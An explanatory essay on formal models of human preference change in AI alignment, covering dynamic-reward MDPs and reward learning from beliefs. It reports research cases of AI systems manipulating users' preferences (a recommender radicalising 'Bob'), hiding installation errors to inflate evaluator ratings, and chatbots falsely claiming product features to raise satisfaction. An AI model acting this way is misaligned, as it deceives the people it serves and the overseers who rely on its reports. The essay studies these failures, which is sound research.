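# Value change, belief change and self-knowledge in formal models of human preference

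## How formal models represent a person whose preferences can change

A formal model of human preference assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists fit such models to predict what people will choose. AI researchers call the rule that assigns the numbers a reward function, and they train systems that act for people, such as recommender systems and chatbots, to bring about outcomes with high numbers. The usual models keep the reward function fixed, but people's preferences change, and a system that someone consults every day can be one of the causes.

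A person who suddenly rates an activity much higher than before may have changed their values, meaning what they care about for its own sake. They may instead have learned something about the world, or discovered that they had wanted this all along. An AI assistant could cause any of these, and most people would judge it differently for instilling a new craving than for correcting a mistake. Yet the central model in this field represents the whole person with one parameter that can change. It extends an older model of decisions, the Markov decision process.

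### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation the chooser faces next. Bellman and Howard introduced MDPs around 1960, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. MDPs are now the dominant framework both for economists who estimate models of choice and for researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

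A model of a person with one houseplant has two states, a healthy plant and a wilting one, and two actions each day, watering and skipping. The transitions give the probability of each next state. Watering always makes the plant healthy the next day. If the person skips watering, a healthy plant wilts half the time and a wilting plant stays wilting. The reward is 3 for a day with a healthy plant and 0 for a day with a wilting one, minus 1 for the effort of watering. The process is "Markov" because tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, not on how the plant got there.

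A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the horizon, which is the number of steps that count. If only today counts, skipping is better, because it brings a reward of 3 and watering brings 2. If two days count, watering today brings 2 and then a healthy plant worth 3 tomorrow, for a total of 5. Skipping today brings 3 and then an even chance of 3 or nothing, for an average total of 4.5. The longer horizon reverses the choice because it includes the effect of today's watering on tomorrow's state.

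### Learning the reward function from choices

A real person's reward function is harder to write down than the houseplant owner's, so designers try to infer it, which is called reward learning. They may infer it from the person's own behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or from the person's judgements about which of two outputs is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots.

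Either way the designer needs an assumption about how reward leads to choice. It will not do to assume that people always pick the best option, since a single slip would then rule out the true reward function. The usual assumption is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose noisily but favour better options:

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, R(a) is the reward of that option, and the sum runs over every option a′ on offer. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

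Suppose Ana rates a running class at 3 and a film evening at 5, and β sets how strongly her ratings determine her choices. With β = 1, she goes to the class on about 12% of evenings and the film on 88%. With β = 3, she goes to the class about once in 400 evenings. If she talks to an AI assistant and afterwards rates the class at 7, then with β = 1 she goes to the class on about 88% of evenings and the film on 12%.

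A reward learner runs this calculation backwards, inferring the ratings from the percentages. Under the softmax rule, the odds between two options depend only on β times the difference in their rewards, so ratings of 103 and 105 would produce the same percentages as ratings of 3 and 5. The learner can therefore infer how far apart Ana's ratings are, relative to her noise, but not their absolute level.

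Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use bounded rationality to justify the exponential form of the softmax rule. They suppose that a person settles for an expected reward slightly below the best available, and show that the softmax distribution meets this condition while assuming as little else as possible (it has the maximum entropy). Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, presents the softmax rule as the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The main axiom is that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

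That axiom fails when options are similar, as Pitis acknowledges. If Ana can also choose a second screening of the same film, also worth 5, the rule predicts that she will run on 6% of evenings instead of 12%, although the extra screening gives her no reason to run less. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for artificial agents, not as a description of people. Human errors are not evenly scattered, either. Standard methods treat β as one fixed measure of overall noise, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes, so a systematic bias in the feedback can end up in the learned reward function as if it were a preference.

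### Letting the reward function change

If a designer runs the same learning method on the same person at two different times, it may well return two different functions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build their model on this observation. By a person's reward function they mean, informally, whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would return if somebody applied it to that person now. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of components:

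M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world, as in an ordinary MDP.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters the person can have. Each θ in it fixes one reward function, and Carroll and colleagues let it stand for everything in the person that affects how they evaluate things.
- A is the set of actions, and these are the AI system's actions. The person evaluates; the system acts.
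- T gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). Because the action aₜ appears in it, what the system does now can alter what the person will want later.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Every member of the family can score every step, including steps that happen while the person has some other θ.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) scores each step separately under every set of preferences the person could have, which together make up Θ. The same step can therefore be good by the person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has a single member, so each step has only one score.

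### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's first worked case concerns Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Only Bob changes, not the outside world. He starts with the parameter θ_natural. Showing him the content gives him θ_influenced at the next step, and doing nothing gives him θ_natural. His natural reward function assigns −100 to showing the content and 10 to doing nothing, while his influenced function assigns them 100 and −100. Each function also applies to times when Bob has the other one, so natural Bob does not want to be shown the content even in a future in which he has come to like it.

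What should the system maximise? One candidate is the real-time-reward objective, which scores each step by the function Bob has at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A system that influences Bob at every one of H steps pays 100 once, while he is still his natural self, and collects 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone brings 10H. The second total is larger for one step or two, and from three steps on the first one is. Waiting before influencing him only loses 90 for each step of delay. The alternative, the initial-reward objective, scores every step by the function Bob had at the start, whatever has become of him since:

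U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Now the influencing action costs 100 every time and never pays anything back.

| Steps (H) | Real-time reward, always influence | Real-time reward, do nothing | Initial reward, always influence | Initial reward, do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

A system can learn to change Bob's preferences without being designed to persuade him. Under the real-time objective, his reward function is one more part of the environment that the system can change, like the state of the houseplant, and losing 100 once is worthwhile if the system then gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have an objective close to this one, because a click records how the user evaluates an item at the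 moment of clicking. They also prove a more general result for deterministic models in which a person can change from one reward function to a second but not back. If the long-run average reward after the change, evaluated by the second function, exceeds the best average available without the change, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change.

A defender of the real-time objective can reply that, if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best thing to do. But the sum adds points felt by natural Bob to points felt by influenced Bob, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons across time make sense. Subtracting 200 from both of influenced Bob's ratings makes the content worth −100 to him and doing nothing −300. Under the softmax rule his choices stay the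 same, yet the real-time sum now favours leaving him alone at every horizon. So if the only evidence is the choices Bob makes under each function, it cannot show whether the real-time objective favours influencing him.

Perhaps natural Bob's rating is too mild, and someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist should count the loss of all the years to come. To block the influence over 100 steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and natural Bob would have to respond in turn, without end.

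The initial-reward objective avoids both difficulties because it uses one function throughout. It also fits a common procedure in which designers learn a reward model once and then train a system to maximise it. But it protects Bob only because he starts as his natural self. If he had started out influenced, the same objective would favour showing him conspiracy content forever, and influencing him again if he drifted back by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The objective can also change people. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Maximising his initial reward function means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would experience a reward of −10 at every step.

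### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of rewards when R_θ gives the reward at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because the only optimal policy under his natural reward function is never to influence him, while the only optimal policy under his influenced one is always to influence him.

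A person's reward function can change without making the best choice ambiguous. Suppose an assistant books Ana's evenings, and that talking to it could raise her rating of the running class from 3 to 4.5. The film evening, rated 5, would still rate highest under both her old and new reward functions, so the assistant could book it without choosing between them. If the conversation could raise the class to 7, the film would rate highest under the old function and the class under the new one. The numbers therefore matter as much as the structure, as Carroll and colleagues concede about Bob. They chose his ratings as plausible results of reward learning and did not measure them from a real person.

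When it is ambiguous whose evaluation counts, somebody has to decide. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such decisions, including real-time reward and initial reward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that once preferences can change, the goal of aligning a system with them is underdetermined until one assumes which preferences should count.

Moving θ into the state and writing one reward function that depends on it does not remove the need to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any objective, an ordinary MDP with the whole history in its state has exactly the same optimal policies, but the designer must choose that objective first. If the reward function scores each step by the person's current θ, it is the real-time objective again, under which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist from three steps on. Otherwise, the designer still has to specify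 which θ to use for scoring each step.

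## One parameter for three different changes

Ana rated the running class at 3 before she talked to the AI assistant and at 7 afterwards. Suppose she arrives at her ratings by a simple rule:

rating = w × p + e

Here w is how much she cares about being fit, p is the probability she gives to the class improving her fitness, and e is how much she expects to enjoy the class itself. Before the conversation, w = 10, p = 0.2 and e = 1, so the class is worth 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3 to her. She prefers the film, which is worth 5.

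The assistant could bring the class to 7 by changing any one of these numbers. It might show her good evidence that weekly classes work, which raises p to 0.6. It might ask about the sports she played at school, which makes her realise how much she likes running in a group and raises e to 5. She would always have enjoyed the class that much, but she had misjudged herself. Or it might praise athletic people until she cares three times as much about fitness, which raises w to 30, though she doesn't think the class is any more effective or pleasant than before.

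| What changed | w | p | e | Rating of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Her belief about the class | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Her knowledge of what she enjoys | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 |
| Her values | 30 | 0.2 | 1 | 7 |

A DR-MDP that covers only the class and the film keeps only the last column. One θ stands for ratings of 3 for the class and 5 for the film, another stands for ratings of 7 and 5, and Ana moves from the first to the second in the same week whatever the cause. Any objective that scores her evenings by θ alone therefore treats the three cases alike. The initial-reward objective favours booking the film every week, because 5 is more than 3, even if she rated the class 3 because she was mistaken about what it does. The real-time objective favours booking the class, even if the assistant raised her rating by making her anxious about her body.

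Adding more options makes the three changes a little easier to tell apart. Suppose Ana also considers a swimming lesson, which she thinks has a 0.5 probability of improving her fitness and which she doesn't expect to enjoy at all. She rates it 5. Changing w to 30 would raise the rating to 15, while the other two changes would leave it at 5. The value change would then have its own θ, but the belief change and the self-knowledge would still share one.

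### How reward learning merges them

The three changes are merged because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the current learning technique returns. Whether Ana's reward function has changed therefore depends partly on the technique. A technique that records only her ratings will return a new function in all three cases. If the technique also involved asking her for p and storing the answer separately, it would return the same function as before when only p had changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this consequence, leaving open what ought to count as reward change and using the best available technique to decide.

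The available techniques do little to separate changes in values, beliefs and self-knowledge. Most assume that people choose by the softmax rule and know all the relevant facts, so the fitted model can explain a mistake only through the reward function. A model fitted to a weak chess player's moves may imply that the player is trying to lose. If someone has just had breakfast and refuses a second one, the model may imply that they dislike breakfast. This is why Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" instead of a preference.

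In an experiment with human raters, a change of belief appeared as a change of preference. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing pairs of clips. One clip in each pair showed a faster drive, which would be dangerous if the car carried it out imperfectly, and the other showed a slower, safer drive. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash preferred the safer clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

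The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered the 46 people in each group who remained after attention checks, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. A crash video might also make people more afraid of crashes in general, which is different from learning that this car drives badly. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed, and had a language model score the replies for how safe they made the car sound. The scores were lower after the crash video, so beliefs about the car probably changed. A standard reward learner uses only the comparisons, and would fit a different reward function to each group.

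The confusion also affects what a system learns to do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system does and rates what they believe happened. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if it were of what actually happened. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore gives the highest rank to the policy that looks best to the evaluator. A system can raise its score by doing better work or by giving the evaluator a more favorable belief about what it did.

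### Whether separation is too hard

Carroll and colleagues do not claim that one parameter describes people well. If someone's preferences about an AI system changed only because their beliefs about the world did, they write, "it seems strange to model this as a 'reward function change'". They think it is important to model beliefs separately, but they keep the single parameter because separating beliefs is difficult and would still require normative choices, and because a person's "true reward function" may be inaccessible or may not exist.

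The difficulty does arise when the only data are choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers a proposer who wants only money and another who cares equally about both players' payoffs, and pairs each with three possible beliefs about which offers will succeed. In four of the six combinations, the proposer offers exactly half. A selfish proposer will offer half if he expects the chance of acceptance to climb from zero to certainty as the offer approaches half. If he expects even a token offer to succeed half the time, his best offer is a quarter.

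Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) describes how economists now do this routinely. The Health and Retirement Study, an American survey, asks respondents for the percent chance that they will live to 75 or beyond. With such answers, a researcher can estimate how patient people are without assuming that they forecast their own lives correctly. Someone could likewise ask Ana for p before and after the conversation. If it went from 0.2 to 0.6, the change in belief would account for all four points of the rise, since 10 × 0.4 = 4.

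People report probabilities imperfectly, and their errors distort the learner's estimate of w. Suppose Ana now believes 0.6 but says 0.4. Expected enjoyment accounts for 1 point of her rating of 7, which leaves 6 for fitness. The learner would compute 6 / 0.4 = 15 and wrongly conclude that w had risen from 10 to 15. This is still better than using a single θ, where the learner would attribute the whole rise in her rating to reward change. Errors at low probabilities distort the estimate more. If she had said 0.05 instead of 0.2 at the start, the learner would have estimated w at 40 instead of 10.

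*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. It also shows that, under some further assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In its experiments, better models of people led to better reward functions. Separating the three kinds of change can therefore be worthwhile even when the separation is imperfect.

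In favourable cases a learner can even separate goals from beliefs without asking about beliefs at all. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, start from the observation that people who compare two short stretches of behaviour also consider what will probably happen next. They score a stretch by the sum of its rewards plus a number V for the state in which it ends, which stands for the future the person expects from there:

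score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The learner fits r and V together. V can reflect false beliefs about the world without distorting r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, if r and V reproduce all of the person's comparisons, then r correctly ranks the person's long-run preferences. The first axiom is that some reward function expresses those preferences. The second is that the person judges each stretch by the future they imagine following it, and imagines that the stretch's effects eventually fade.

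They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so that every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, yet the learner recovered the same reward function from both, after roughly 15,000 comparisons each. Learning went faster when both stretches in a pair ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. In Ana's case, that would mean asking her to compare a class and a film that would leave her equally fit, so that p did not affect her answer.

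The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, which real people will not do, and their beliefs stayed fixed throughout. Still, the result shows that separation is possible in principle from choices alone, given the right assumptions and enough of the right comparisons.

Another approach is to ask people for ratings after they have seen the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers simulated by a larger language model. When the shoppers rated the advice straight away, their satisfaction rose during training, while the true value of their purchases, measured by whether the product met their requirement and at what price, fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say, for instance, that televisions had a resolution they lacked. It had changed the shoppers' expectations but not their requirements. When the shoppers saw a simulated outcome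 of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and true value rose together. If Ana rates the class after attending it for two months, she knows whether she is fitter, and her rating no longer depends on a forecast.

These methods weaken the argument from difficulty for beliefs about the world, but they do much less to separate a change in e from a change in w. Asking Ana for p leaves both possibilities open, and Marklund and Van Roy's learner would put her enjoyment and her concern for fitness into the same function r. Several models give self-beliefs their own variable, but this requires more assumptions about the person.

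### Whether separation avoids normative choices

Carroll and colleagues add that a designer who models beliefs separately must still decide what to do with them. The objective should not reward the system for worsening a person's beliefs, for example through deception. One way to prevent that is to score every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. But suppose the class really does improve fitness with probability 0.6, and Ana still thinks the probability is 0.2. The class is worth 7 under the correct beliefs, so the assistant should book it although she would rather see the film. People would disagree about whether that is help or paternalism. Somebody must also decide what the correct probability is, which is easier for exercise than for politics or religion.

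All of this is true, but it does not favour the single parameter, which also requires a choice of objective. The initial-reward objective gives Ana's mistaken 0.2 the same authority as her concern for fitness, because it protects θ and both are part of θ. That too is a normative position, and a designer may adopt it without noticing. A model with separate variables can express policies that a model with one θ cannot, such as correcting her beliefs while leaving her values alone. It can also record that p rose from 0.2 to 0.6 without a judgement on whether the rise was good.

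### Whether there is a true reward function to find

The last reason concerns the function that would specify what a person wants, all things considered, in every state they might be in. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to find it. A designer could correct people's feedback for every bias, which would take a complete model of human error. Nobody has such a model, the softmax rule is plainly wrong in places, and there are proofs that no method can, in general, learn people's biases from their behaviour. The designer could instead put people in a position to give unbiased feedback, but the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described such an ideal judge in 1952, thought the judge would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single correct function exists. They conclude that learned reward functions which change, or seem to, are the best that designers will have.

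This is a good argument against assuming one fixed function behind all of Ana's ratings, but a weaker one against dividing θ into parts. We can notice that p has changed without knowing what Ana would want if she were omniscient, or assuming that w has a final, correct value. Even if her concern for fitness drifted for the rest of her life, she would still have learned something about running classes this week.

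The argument does bear on self-knowledge. Saying that e rose to 5 because she found out what she had always liked assumes that there was a fact about her enjoyment before she knew it. This is easy to accept for a running class, since she could have tried one. It is much less clear that there was already a fact about whether she wants to be a parent or a soldier, and if there was no such fact, the conversation created her preference rather than revealing it.

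### Putting θ into the state

Including the person in the state of an ordinary MDP is not enough to distinguish the three changes. A factored MDP, whose state consists of several variables, could have one variable for the evening of the week and another for θ, with one reward function that depends on both. This separates Ana from the world but still represents her with a single variable. After the conversation, the state contains "θ: class 7, film 5" whichever of the three changes took place.

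A designer could go further and put w, p and e into the state as three variables. That would separate the changes, but because θ had been divided, not because it had been moved into the state. If the reward is still w × p + e, it comes to 7 in every case, so maximising it doesn't favour informing Ana over changing her values. The designer would have to write an objective that treats the variables differently.

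The factored MDP also leaves unclear how to score the step on which Ana changes. She begins that step with one θ and ends it with another, and the reward function has to use one of them or a mixture. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring by the earlier θ, which seems the natural reading, arbitrarily ignores the later one.

Their proof that any objective turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP sets the reward to zero at every step until the last, when it equals the objective's score for the whole history stored in the state. Suppose the assistant can talk to Ana during a film on the first of two evenings and book the class on the second. This plan scores 5 + 7 = 12 by her real-time ratings and 5 + 3 = 8 by her initial ratings, while two films with no conversation score 10 by either. Both objectives yield valid MDPs, but the two MDPs have opposite solutions.

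Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers in a DR-MDP may not be enough to determine which objective is right. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but will want once she is energised. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob in the conspiracy case. Many people would favour Bob's preferences from before the influence and Diana's from after it, but no general objective can do both, because the two models are mathematically identical.

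A model that leaves out whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana is arguably incomplete. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but answer that eliciting everything relevant from people would be very hard in practice. In Ana's case, though, we can identify some of what is missing as the three columns of the table that θ leaves out.

The history also includes the assistant's actions, so a designer could try to use them instead of those columns, but this works only if each action has one kind of effect. The objective might count Ana's new rating if it followed an accurate report about running classes and ignore it if it followed a sales pitch. But an accurate report that most people in her neighbourhood who joined a weekly class got fitter may raise p, and may also raise w by making fitness seem like something that people like her care about.

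## Belief change: wanting something else because the facts look different

People want most things because of what they expect those things to bring about. Ana's rule for rating the running class is a simple case of expected utility:

U(a) = Σ b(o | a) × v(o)

Here a is an action and the sum runs over its possible outcomes o. The probability the person gives to o if they take a is b(o | a), and v(o) is how much they value o. The class has two outcomes that matter to Ana. If it makes her fitter, she gets 10 for fitness and 1 for enjoyment, so v = 11. If it doesn't, she gets only the enjoyment, so v = 1. At p = 0.2 this gives 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3, as before.

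A belief change replaces b with some other b′ and leaves v unchanged. Ana's preference flips from the film to the class when p passes 0.4, but she still values a class that works at 11 and one that doesn't at 1. If the assistant had tripled her concern for fitness instead, the 11 would have become 31. Because v is fixed, changing her beliefs about fitness cannot move her rating of the class below 1 or above 11, and if she cared nothing for fitness, no evidence about it would change her rating.

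### Derived and fundamental preferences

Ana's preference for the class over the film is derived, because it depends on what she believes the class will do. Her preference for being fit over being unfit is fundamental in this model, because it rests on no further belief. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* works out the logic of derived preferences without using numbers. In its main example, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, then learns that it contains old fish and no longer wants it. The person may or may not eat, and the fish may or may not be fresh, so there are four possible states. Eating fresh sushi ranks highest, eating old sushi lowest, and not eating in between. Learning that the fish is old does not change this ranking.

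The news changes a separate ranking of the same states by how plausible they are. To decide between eating and not eating, the person compares the most plausible state in which they eat with the most plausible state in which they don't, and prefers the better one. While they assume the fish is fresh, they compare fresh sushi with no sushi. After the news, they compare old sushi with no sushi, so their preference reverses. Lang and van der Torre contrast this with someone whose tastes change, so that they grow tired of one brand of mustard and come to like another. They also discuss someone who wants a walk until it starts to rain. That person's beliefs change too, but only because the world did, and they were never mistaken. Ana's p could rise in the same way if the class hired a better coach.

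The plausibility rankings and expected utility can give different results. Under the rankings, learning something the person already took for granted doesn't change their preferences, provided the news doesn't reorder the states. Expected utility allows such news to change them. Give fresh sushi a value of 1, no sushi 0 and old sushi −5, and suppose the diner is 80% sure the fish is fresh. Eating is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the diner declines. If the waiter then confirms that the fish is fresh, eating is worth 1 and the diner accepts. An assistant can therefore reverse someone's preference by telling them what they already thought likely.

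Whether a person's values seem to have changed depends on how finely the model describes the states. Lang and van der Torre observe that if the language had a word for eating but none for freshness, the diner's ranking of the states would itself have reversed. The single parameter θ is coarse in the same way when it records a rating for the class but not for a class that works. If Ana cares about fitness only because she thinks it prevents heart disease, a finer model would treat w = 10 as derived too, and someone could extend this reasoning to claim that all preference change is belief change. So a preference is fundamental only relative to a model, and a useful model must include the facts that an AI system might tell her.

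When a designer mistakes a derived preference for a fundamental one, even a small error can have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

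They then build a model with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a goal worth a great deal. The agent can reach the goal only through the unpleasant step. After the goal it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time for another chance. If the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

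Now suppose the learned score for the unpleasant step partly includes the value of what it leads to, so the step scores 5 instead of −1. By the learned scores, the full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stops halfway and stays there earns 5 per step. The agent trained on these scores stays there, and the person gets −1 per step forever, the worst average any policy in the model can produce. Marklund and colleagues prove that standard reward learning leads to this outcome in their model if the goal is large enough and people compare single moves with the future in mind, because the learned reward for a state then includes everything the person expects to follow from it.

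### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When a person rates an AI system's work without seeing all of it, the rating is a derived preference that depends on what they think the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* represents those beliefs with a matrix B, which has a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible history. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that history after that observation. Let G be the list of every history's return, which is its total reward by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator's ratings are then B × G, so each rating is an average of true returns weighted by belief. Because G is fixed, any difference between a rating and the true return comes from the evaluator's beliefs.

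In the paper's installation example, an AI agent sets up software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent installs a driver, worth 1. It can stop there or try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also try with a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further 1. The log shows a successful install whether or not errors are suppressed, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, so the evaluator has to guess which happened.

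Suppose that the second package installs half the time, and that an evaluator who sees the ambiguous log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The rating for that log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure that the agent logs openly gets −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the agent's rating from −4 to −2 but lowers the true return from −4 to −5. The table gives each policy's averages for this case and for a second one, in which the package installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that an ambiguous log conceals a failure.

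| Agent's policy | True return (50% success) | Rating (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Rating (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF selects the policy with the highest rating. If the evaluator is less suspicious, that policy hides errors, although logging them has the higher true return. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent gets a better rating than the best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates its work by more. If the evaluator is suspicious, the agent should stop, because the package will probably fail. But stopping looks like a cover-up, so RLHF selects trying anyway and logging everything. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return so that the evaluator will underestimate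 its work less. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next week.

The paper proves that, if what happened fully determines the observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a policy that is best. Overjustification is the more surprising of the two, because the agent conceals nothing and the evaluator ends up with more accurate beliefs but a worse result.

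A learner that knew B could infer the returns from the ratings. In tests with a simulated evaluator, this correction led to the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the paper attributes one of these successes to luck. It failed in the installation example with 50% success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the two returns. A reward function that favors suppressing errors can therefore fit the ratings perfectly.

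### Learning from evaluators who are wrong

Nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace histories with features, the properties of a result that the person cares about. (This is Leon Lang, who also worked on the installation example, and not the Jérôme Lang of the sushi.) Every result has some true strength of each feature, and the person believes it has some strength, perhaps wrongly:

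rating = Σ believed strength × weight

true return = Σ true strength × weight

The weights are the person's values and are the same in both lines. If the learner knows the believed strengths, it can solve for the weights from the ratings and then apply them to the true strengths.

In one of their examples, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. A story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons gets a 1. Another, with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, gets a 4. If N and M are the values the child places on one unit of each feature, then N + M = 1 and 3N + 2M = 4, so N = 2 and M = −1. The child likes non-linear storytelling and dislikes moral lessons. The other two ratings give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. With these four values, the learner can score any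 story whose features it knows.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner recovers the true return function if the person's believed feature combinations span the true ones, meaning that the learner can build every combination that really occurs by adding and scaling combinations the person believed they were rating. The beliefs don't have to be correct. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a security hole in a piece of code and never rates code that they think has one. Their ratings then carry no information about how they value security holes, and the learner may infer that the reviewer likes them. If the reviewer also rates one piece of code in which they do notice a hole, the learner can recover the weights of all the features, even though the reviewer still misses the first hole.

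The same method works for Ana. Given that she rated the class at 3 when her belief was 0.2 and at 7 when it was 0.6, the learner can solve 0.2w + e = 3 and 0.6w + e = 7 to get w = 10 and e = 1. This works whether or not her belief of 0.6 was accurate. The calculation assumes that w and e were the same on both occasions, so it cannot be evidence that her values did not change.

It also requires the learner to know her beliefs, and more ratings will not make up for getting them wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must estimate the relevant beliefs itself. Their bound on its error has one term that shrinks with more comparisons and another that shrinks only as the estimated beliefs improve. Lang and Forré partly relax the requirement to know the person's beliefs. A learner can use a richer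 belief model than the person's own, as long as it can reproduce every rating and return that the person's model could. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity, the learner still recovers the right return function. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried it.

### Evidence that raters use their beliefs

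These models assume that people's beliefs about a system affect how they rate it. The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues supports this, since raters who had seen a crash chose more cautiously than raters who had seen good driving. Each participant compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In one pair, the car overtakes a slow vehicle in one clip and waits behind it in the other. Overtaking is better if the car can be trusted to get back into its lane, so the answer depends on how much the viewer trusts the car. The participants knew that their answers would be used to improve the car, which gave them a reason to think about its abilities.

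The study recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks. A test across the three groups found a difference (p = 0.033). The effect size (Cliff's delta) between the crash group and the good-driving group was 0.31. This means that if we drew one person at random from each, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this effect small, and they excluded over 40% of the participants. But it came from one short video, and people who use an AI system every day see far more of what it does.

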